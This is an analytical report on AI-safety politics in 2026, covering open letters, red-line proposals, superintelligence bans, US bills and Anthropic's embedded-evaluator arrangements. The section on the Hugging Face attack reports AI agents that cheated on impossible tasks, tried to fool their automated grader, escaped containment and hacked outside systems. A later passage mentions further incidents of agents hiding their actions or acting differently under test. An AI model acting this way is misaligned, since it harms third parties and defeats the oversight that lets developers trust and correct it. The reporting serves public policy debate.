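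Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes part of the difference to public anger about data centres, which had grown since the earlier resignations. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. The size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right, since a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

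### The accusations of September 2026

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed support. Critics who had seen the 2023 sentence as advertising now had something more specific to criticize.

#### David Sacks on regulation and lawsuits

Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's adviser on AI until March, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect the leading companies from newer rivals. He wrote that if their unreleased models were frightening, the companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they weren't being purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*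 quotes both remarks.

The companies reply to the first point that one company can't solve the problem by slowing down, since its competitors would carry on. Sacks answered this by telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He is right that they could do more without a law, but an agreement between two companies wouldn't bind Google, xAI or anyone in China.

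Whether a rule amounts to regulatory capture depends on its contents. An expensive licence for every developer would protect large companies, while a test for only the most capable models would burden those companies first. Amodei's motives don't determine which kind of rule a legislator writes.

Sacks makes a good point about liability. Gavin Baker, another investor, said outside evaluators could become important in limiting AI companies' future liability, according to Asianet Newsable. A company that has passed an official test can tell a court that it took reasonable care.

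But fear of lawsuits doesn't explain the 2023 sentence. A lawyer worried about liability would be unlikely to advise a chief executive to announce that the company's technology might cause extinction, because a victim could later quote the statement to show that the company knew about the danger. Fear of lawsuits also makes sense only if the products could do serious damage, so even if Sacks is right that the companies have a selfish reason to be careful, that is no reason to think the danger is imaginary.

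#### Michael Burry on share offerings

Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the proposed slowdown self-serving. He wrote that competition was "coming up fast", so slower progress would help the leading companies. He also suggested that talk of dangerous AI was useful "hype & puffery" before those companies sold shares to the public.

A slowdown helps the leading companies only if it also applies to the companies behind them. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals would catch up. Amodei wanted common standards among democratic governments and negotiations with China, so Burry's suspicion is reasonable. Nadella's support is harder to explain this way, because he argued in the same debate that a handful of companies shouldn't control AI and called for broad access to open-source models.

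The timing fits Anthropic best, because its share offering was then expected within weeks. OpenAI had postponed its own to the following year, and Google DeepMind's parent company has been publicly traded since 2004. None of the three companies was preparing a share offering in May 2023, but hype can also impress private investors, and Anthropic had announced a $450 million investment a week before the sentence came out.

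Warnings are also a risky way to advertise. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's post by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). A company that only wanted to raise its share price would have safer ways to do it than encouraging people to outlaw its main project.

Trump's criticism conflicts with Burry's. Trump called the warnings a hoax, but he also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules could bankrupt the companies, asking for them wasn't the self-serving move Burry described.

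## What have signatories asked governments to forbid or require?

The one-sentence statement of 2023 left governments to work out how to prevent extinction from AI. Since then, signatories have proposed specific rules, including lines that no AI system may cross, a ban on superintelligence, limits on automated AI research, and standards for keeping dangerous models off the internet. Governments have enacted very little of this.

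### Red lines

#### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

American and Chinese scientists sign the same text at the International Dialogues. Chinese officials could dismiss a rule proposed only by American scientists as an attempt to hold China back. The page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell next to Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. None of them can commit a government, but they can show that experts on both sides accept a wording.

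In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

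The Hugging Face incident shows that such a line can be hard to apply. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on their own, but whether they crossed the line depends on whether the harm was "serious", and the scientists gave no figure for that. The line on self-improvement has a larger gap, because AI can do a growing share of a company's research without crossing it, as long as people at the company approve and help.

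The group met again in Venice in September 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that three Turing Award winners were among those calling for better safeguards. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants added that red lines should account for both what a system can do and how inclined it is to do it. Banning any system able to copy itself would outlaw many useful products, because almost any AI agent that can manage files and rent servers could do so. Banning only systems inclined to copy themselves would be narrower, but inspectors would have to test for that inclination, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test.

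#### The Global Call

More than 200 people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, released on 22 September 2025 as the UN General Assembly opened. They included 10 Nobel laureates, as well as scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025).

The Beijing lines were mostly about how AI systems behave. Jackson reported that the Global Call's organisers also gave examples of things people shouldn't do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or using it to impersonate a human. CoinGeek quoted other examples from the campaign's website, including social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks.

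The signatories asked for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. They suggested that governments could draft the red lines, scientists could publish standards for checking compliance, and international forums could endorse the red lines, with a binding treaty to follow.

To show that this was feasible, the organisers pointed out that AI companies already apply some red lines in their own safety policies. That is decent evidence that people can write a line precisely enough to test a model against it. It is poor evidence that the line will hold, because a company can move a line it drew itself. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safety measures, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

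#### Will governments meet the deadline?

Governments will almost certainly miss the Global Call's end-of-2026 deadline for an agreement. By 5 December 2026 they had less than four weeks left and no draft. In late September, two of the organisations behind the Global Call were still asking them to open negotiations.

The widest agreement of the year was a declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi in February, in which 86 states, including the United States and China, called for "safe, reliable, and sustainable" AI. The declaration contains only voluntary measures, according to UNN's *86 countries signed a declaration on "safe" artificial intelligence*.

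Governments had accepted a few of the lines before the campaign began. The European Union has prohibited social scoring by AI since February 2025. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed, though not in a treaty, that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both lines concern how people use AI. Governments have been slower to agree on how AI systems themselves may behave, perhaps because that would require inspecting the systems.

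### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much broader request. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They would lift it only once there is a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and once the public strongly supports it.

More than 700 people had signed the statement when it came out. CyberScoop listed Hinton and Bengio among them, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry and an adviser to the Pope also signed. Bannon and Rice agree on very little else, so a politician can't easily dismiss the request as a project of one party. But signatories had to agree only that superintelligence should wait, not on who should enforce the prohibition or what powers enforcement would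 require.

#### Who would judge the scientific consensus?

The signatories didn't say who would judge whether experts broadly agree. One candidate is the UN's existing Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could report on the state of expert opinion, much as the UN's climate panel does, but someone would still have to decide how much agreement counts as "broad".

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues shows that a consensus was far away then, because only about 42% of the researchers put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%. If a consensus means nine in ten, that share would have had to more than double, and no aviation regulator would accept even a 5% risk.

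More fundamentally, consensus could be impossible because the prohibition rules out building and testing the machine, which is how scientists usually find out whether one is safe. They would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, which might behave differently. Supporters can answer that if nobody can establish safety without taking the risk, that is a reason to keep the prohibition. That position is consistent, but it means the prohibition might be permanent.

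The wording also requires confidence that superintelligence "will be done" safely. Even if scientists knew of a safe method, they would have to judge whether companies would use it properly, which depends partly on laws and inspectors.

#### Who would judge public consent?

The signatories also didn't say who would judge whether the public had given strong consent. An opinion poll would be the cheapest method, and the institute published one of 2,000 American adults with the statement. In that poll, 5% supported fast, unregulated development and 73% wanted robust regulation. The 64% who opposed developing superhuman AI for now include both people who would accept it once it was proven safe and people who never want it, so this figure doesn't show whether strong consent is achievable.

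Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population. If superintelligence could kill everyone, it's hard to see why their consent should be enough, but no one has a way to ask everyone else. Votes by national parliaments are probably the most practical substitute, and would at least follow a public debate. But many governments don't answer to their voters, and China's consent would in practice mean the consent of its leadership.

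The public condition adds to the scientific one because experts might agree that a system is controllable while most people object to the jobs it would take or the power it would give its owner. The signatories asked for both conditions because people could also be persuaded to want an unsafe product.

#### Objections

Some critics object to banning a technology at all. Russell replied that the proposal isn't "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, as quoted in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Drug regulation is a reasonable comparison, since nobody may sell a new drug until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. But drug companies know in advance which trials they have to run, while AI companies don't know what tests would be enough, so for now Russell's requirement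 would work as a ban.

Another difficulty is that a law must apply before superintelligence exists, when nobody can be sure which project would produce it. Legislators could instead restrict large training runs or systems that show certain warning signs, but this would also catch some harmless systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to today's safe applications. The plan depends on the United States and China leading it together.

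The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an opinion piece, criticizes such plans for taking power from individuals and leaving the future to China. The complaint about power has some merit, because Scher and colleagues want all AI chips kept in declared facilities where inspectors would monitor their use, and a government could abuse that control. The complaint about China applies to a ban in the United States alone, but this plan would restrict China too if China agreed to it and complied.

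LeCun has argued that today's large language models are overrated and heading for a technological dead end. If he's right, a prohibition on superintelligence might be unnecessary, but companies would lose little because they could keep selling the models they have. A prohibition would do much more harm if superintelligence is both close and safe, since people could die of diseases it would have cured. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replies that controllable AI tools can cure diseases without superintelligence. They may well cure some, but nobody knows how many cures would require a more capable system.

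### Limiting recursive self-improvement

By September 2026, some campaigners wanted a limit that would apply sooner. On 24 September, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect published "As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement". The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had made a similar request ten days earlier.

The text, on AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Its signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to take those limits as a starting point for one common threshold that outsiders can verify. They also ask for:

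- an independent authority with the power to enforce safety requirements
- auditors who decide for themselves what to test and can publish what they find
- prompt public reports of serious incidents, and ways for governments to shut systems down in a crisis.

Most importantly, the requirements would cover "internal deployment", a company's use of its own unreleased models. A company can automate its research with a model it never releases, so a rule that requires testing only before release could miss recursive self-improvement.

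It isn't obvious what the threshold should measure. Anthropic's safety policy asks whether AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is a better test than how much code AI writes. The company told investors in its stock-market filing that it might meet that definition imminently, so governments that adopted it could have to act almost at once. They would also need an agreed way to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

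By 28 September, 22 organisations and 9 individuals had signed, far fewer than signed the institute's big petitions. This suggests it was more a policy proposal from specialists than a test of support among researchers.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics accused the company in the MisAnthropic Statement of racing towards the danger it warned about. The Center for AI Safety led the statement, and the Future of Life Institute promoted it on its website. The statement had at least 80 names at its release and later passed 1,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

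The signatories wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a different ending, about curbing the company's political influence, which may come from an earlier draft. The signatories don't ask governments for a particular law in either version. Aguirre went further in his own comment, calling on Anthropic to stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and push for legislation that would make its competitors stop too.

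The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) also names Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. He and Tegmark can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved and still want opposite policies, so their signatures shouldn't be counted as support for a slowdown.

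They made three main charges:

**Anthropic has weakened its promises.** This is accurate as far as the February change to its safety policy goes.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic lobbies for rules that suit itself. A draft federal bill that it gave to congressional offices would have overridden parts of state AI law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted to override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a strong national standard, and that it would revise the text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the proposed standard was far too weak. But the draft would also have let the government ask a court to block dangerous models, possibly including Anthropic's own.

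**It is racing to build self-improving AI.** Anthropic's filing supports this claim by describing the use of Claude to build the next Claude as a competitive advantage.

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment. Amodei had already answered similar criticism in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz lists Amodei's counterexamples, which include delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and the dispute with the Pentagon. These cost Anthropic money, so they are good evidence that it sometimes puts other things before profit, but they don't address the charge about self-improvement.

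In a June post, Anthropic wrote that slowing down would be good, but that if it let the least cautious developers catch up, "it could leave everyone less safe". In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Parmy Olson asks why an intelligence explosion would be safer if it started at Anthropic. The company's argument holds only if it would handle one better than its rivals, which it can't demonstrate in advance.

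The Center for AI Safety also claims that safety organisations hesitate to criticise Anthropic because its leadership is "roughly" the field's only funder. That is an exaggeration, since Open Philanthropy was by far the most common philanthropic funder in the conference papers on AI safety. But the worry may become more realistic because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

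### The containment letter

Scientists including Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed an open letter, published on 13 October, in response to AI models that had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, told BetaKit that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

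News reports differ on how many people signed the letter. An AFP report carried by Boursorama (2026) gave about 225 signatories from 21 countries. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gave 463 from 34 countries, and other reports of "about 400" also mention 34 countries. The figure of 225 probably comes from an earlier copy of the list, so 463 is the better number for the published letter.

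The scientists made three requests:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment immediately. At first they should "air gap" these models by default, which means disconnecting them from the internet and other outside networks.
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to write standards for safer ways of giving models internet access, and to keep a record of containment failures.
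3. Organisations should have to report such failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

An air gap would have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face over the internet, and a company can install one without waiting for a treaty. But if "deploy" is read literally, the requirement would take many frontier models off the market, because customers use them over the internet and the best ones are also good at hacking. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes the air gap as a measure for testing. That would be much easier to carry out, but it would leave the risk from released models to the international body, which doesn't exist yet.

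The registry has a strong precedent in aviation, where investigators publish lessons from crashes for every airline to use. Publishing too early could reveal unfixed weaknesses to attackers. The word "eventually" leaves time for repairs, but a deadline would stop companies from using that word to delay indefinitely.

Yann LeCun, who blames the recent incidents mainly on engineering failures, didn't sign. The signatories made a similar diagnosis, calling the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity could still want better containment and a registry. LeCun's argument therefore gives little reason to reject this letter, though it is a reason to reject some of the warnings that Hinton and Bengio have signed.

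### What have governments done?

#### Declarations at the United Nations

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 political leaders as supporters, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. Three days later, AI Safety Connect put the number at more than 27.

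The leaders want AI companies to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI passes certain levels of capability. Stubb would personally like something similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), but he left the proposed institution's form open to avoid losing countries that distrust the UN.

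Much of this resembles what scientists had requested, and similar proposals for incident reports and an international body later appeared in the containment letter. But the declaration isn't binding and sets no capability thresholds. The organisers deliberately left out any request to slow or pause development.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted. The five companies usually counted as frontier developers are all American or belong to American groups, so the leaders who signed can't directly control how most frontier models are trained. They do control access to their own markets, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urged them to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. This could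 work if the European Union and several other large economies acted together, though their own businesses would lose access to the best models.

In the same week, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. American and Chinese officials nevertheless discussed a channel for AI concerns. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that they had promised further talks on AI safety. An agreement between the two governments would cover far more frontier development than the declaration.

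Speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the leaders' call but warned against a "liability shield", a law protecting companies from lawsuits over harm their models cause. A company that had passed an official inspection might ask for one in return. If inspectors then missed a fault, the victims would have nobody to sue.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has since suggested an international "technology stability board" to oversee testing, releases and incident reports. The US government has relied on the voluntary White House accord that six companies accepted in September.

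#### Bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) describes the ban in the table, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the other three proposals.

| Proposal | Who put it forward | Main provisions | Status |
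|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development | Introduced in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Create a federal regulator that can block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Revised bill, not passed |
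| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Create such a regulator and require its approval before an advanced model is released | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Members of Congress, with one Republican backer | Create such a regulator, put government evaluators inside companies, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to the Statement on Superintelligence, but it is hard to define what such a bill should cover. It includes precursor traits so that the law would apply before anyone had built a superintelligence. Reason objected in a headline that this would criminalise AI that people already use. A narrower list of traits would avoid that, but might apply too late to stop a dangerous project.

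The SAFE AI Act is the closest match to the September statement on recursive self-improvement, because it could limit the speed of progress and put evaluators where the internal work happens. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that software progress would become ten times as fast slightly less than 18 months after AI had taken over the research.

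Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Casar has said the next Congress should prioritize a ban on recursive self-improvement alone, which is narrower than the bill he wrote with Sanders.

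## Can AI development be slowed without any company or country falling behind?

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Six weeks later, the heads of four of those companies said they favoured a slower pace. Their companies have since signed a safety accord at the White House, and Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks. But no agreement yet obliges any company or country to slow down.

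### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures within about a day of its release on 28 July. The argument has three steps:

1. The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, so there is a "real risk" that capabilities will grow faster than people can understand or control them.
2. People may therefore need "the option to buy time" for security and oversight, but competition pushes each company and country not to slow down alone.
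3. The world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier together.

The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those tools, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. This wording let two OpenAI employees with different views on a slowdown both sign. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that having no plan for one "would be negligent". Leo Gao went further, writing that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive.

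But preparing to slow AI development gives governments tools that make a slowdown easier to order, so someone who thinks any slowdown would be a mistake has a reason to oppose the preparations too.

The statement may also have helped by showing companies what the others think, whatever the government does. Each company needs to know this if they are in an assurance game. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement creates this common knowledge. He wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

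OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text as companies. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count from the first evening, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, while Musk's xAI was missing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

About a week before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills in an isolated environment, and some of the problems were impossible to solve. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents looked for ways to cheat, divided the work among themselves and tried to fool the automated system that graded them. The break-in was part of this effort. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" and seems to have eventually agreed to an experiment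 that would make it fail its own task.

Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone, and that nobody there knew about the break-in for several days. During the wider episode, which lasted two months, the agents got into other systems, including a group of OpenAI's own computers, and exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet.

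OpenAI first treated the attack as a security problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, and calls it the most severe such case the company has found. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of the damage.

#### How much do outsiders know about it?

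OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate. They came from the non-profits Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and wrote a 91-page report. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* explains that OpenAI limited their investigation to the week of the attack and let them into its offices for only a few days. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months in less depth.

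The investigators had too many records to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to search them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

#### Is it a reason to slow down?

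The employees' statement doesn't mention the attack, but Amodei, who signed it, later gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting slower progress. He argues that a more capable swarm of agents with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet by building a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier, and she wasn't sure there would be another warning.

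Other companies have had similar problems. In May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from several developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped test environments or tried to hide what they had done.

The attack shows that OpenAI's containment and monitoring failed. That alone doesn't show the industry is moving too fast, because a company could build better containment while developing new models at full speed. The failure becomes a reason to slow down if the repairs will take longer than the next big jump in capability. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months implies that they will, but he presents it as a worry and doesn't claim to have measured it.

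The day before the employees' statement came out, Nvidia and dozens of other companies took a different approach, announcing a coalition to build open-source AI tools for defending against cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had slowed some research while it improved its security.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave a second reason for slowing down. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He didn't want to stop training models, but he wanted companies to take enough time to make each one safe and outsiders to confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

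1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outside assessors continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge whether models are aligned, including during training.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
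3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

He committed Anthropic only to the first step, which doesn't itself slow development. But the evaluators could later confirm that a company was keeping a promise to go slower.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to use the extra time for alignment, interpretability, more testing, and what he calls "operational excellence". He also wants the public to have time to debate how society should use AI. If a company spent the time on new products instead, the delay would do little to improve safety.

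#### What the other leaders said

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for slowing down six days earlier in a post called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required" (quoted in The Tribune's *'No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise'*).

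After Amodei's essay, it took only nine hours for the four biggest AI companies to endorse a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But they didn't endorse the same plan:

| Leader | Reply to Amodei | Own proposal or promise |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace the frontier | OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | A standards body that tests frontier models |
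| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | Competitors review each other's models before release |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Supported independent auditors and ways to make this "more than just talk" | A code of conduct for Microsoft's own models, and room for open-source ones |

In a plan he had published in July, Hassabis called for the United States to create a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) explains that developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release to be tested for cyberattack skills, biological risk and signs of deception. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition for selling a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies.

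A body like that would be more independent than evaluators a company chooses for itself. But if it saw models only shortly before release, it would have missed the one that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei's evaluators would work on site, so they might see such a model earlier.

Musk's idea comes from a July interview that he shared again in September, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Competitors have the skill and a good reason to find faults in each other's models. But they also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, and they would get an early look at a rival's product.

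### Objections to pacing

#### The danger is exaggerated

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said shortly before Amodei's essay that AI companies were emphasising security because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to The Indian Express. Trump has called the warnings a hoax.

Huang may be right about the marketing, but OpenAI's agents did break into another company. He also has a stake in the argument, because Nvidia sells the chips companies use to train their models and would presumably sell fewer if those companies slowed down. Earlier that month, Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

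#### One company could simply stop

David Sacks and other critics asked why companies that feared their own models didn't stop building them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander guesses that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%. Its researchers would probably go to competitors and cloud providers would rent its chips to someone else, so progress might even speed up. A company that stopped would also lose its influence over everyone else.

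Alexander would rather see companies state formally that they would slow down if all their competitors did. Protesters led by the activist Michael Trazzi have marched on company headquarters to demand this promise. It's easy to make, because a company has to act on it only if everyone else does too, and competitors would learn more from it than from a general remark about pacing. Companies could also lobby for a coordinated slowdown and develop the technology for checking compliance.

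#### The rules would protect the leaders

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, asked whether a handful of dominant firms should write the rules for the world, and called their plan "a cartel by any other name". His complaint applies mostly to Amodei's second step, in which companies would agree on limits among themselves. It is weaker against a law that restricts only the most capable models, since Cohere's models would presumably be exempt.

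According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulators who could shut it down.

Anthropic's own dispute with the Pentagon suggests he has a point, since an official with the power to delay a model could also use that power to punish a critic. Fixed criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, but they would also slow the regulator down when a model really was dangerous.

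#### Pacing is too weak

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei believes careful work can make the risks very small and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes the risks can be made so small, or how the company would find out in time that it was wrong.

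He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant company and country joined. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A pause that included those states would remove that objection. Amodei's only remaining reasons against it would be his hopes for AI's benefits and his confidence that people can build it safely.

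### Can outsiders check what a company is doing?

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees have offices at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six can't share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

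METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. If METR thinks a required removal goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the removed information.

These terms are better than those the companies first sought. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible in the negotiations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The evaluator had also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and disclose any limits on METR's access.

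Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the first level and is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face, which asked to take part. Hugging Face would know what to look for, but if its sale to Nvidia goes through, it will belong to one of the industry's main suppliers.

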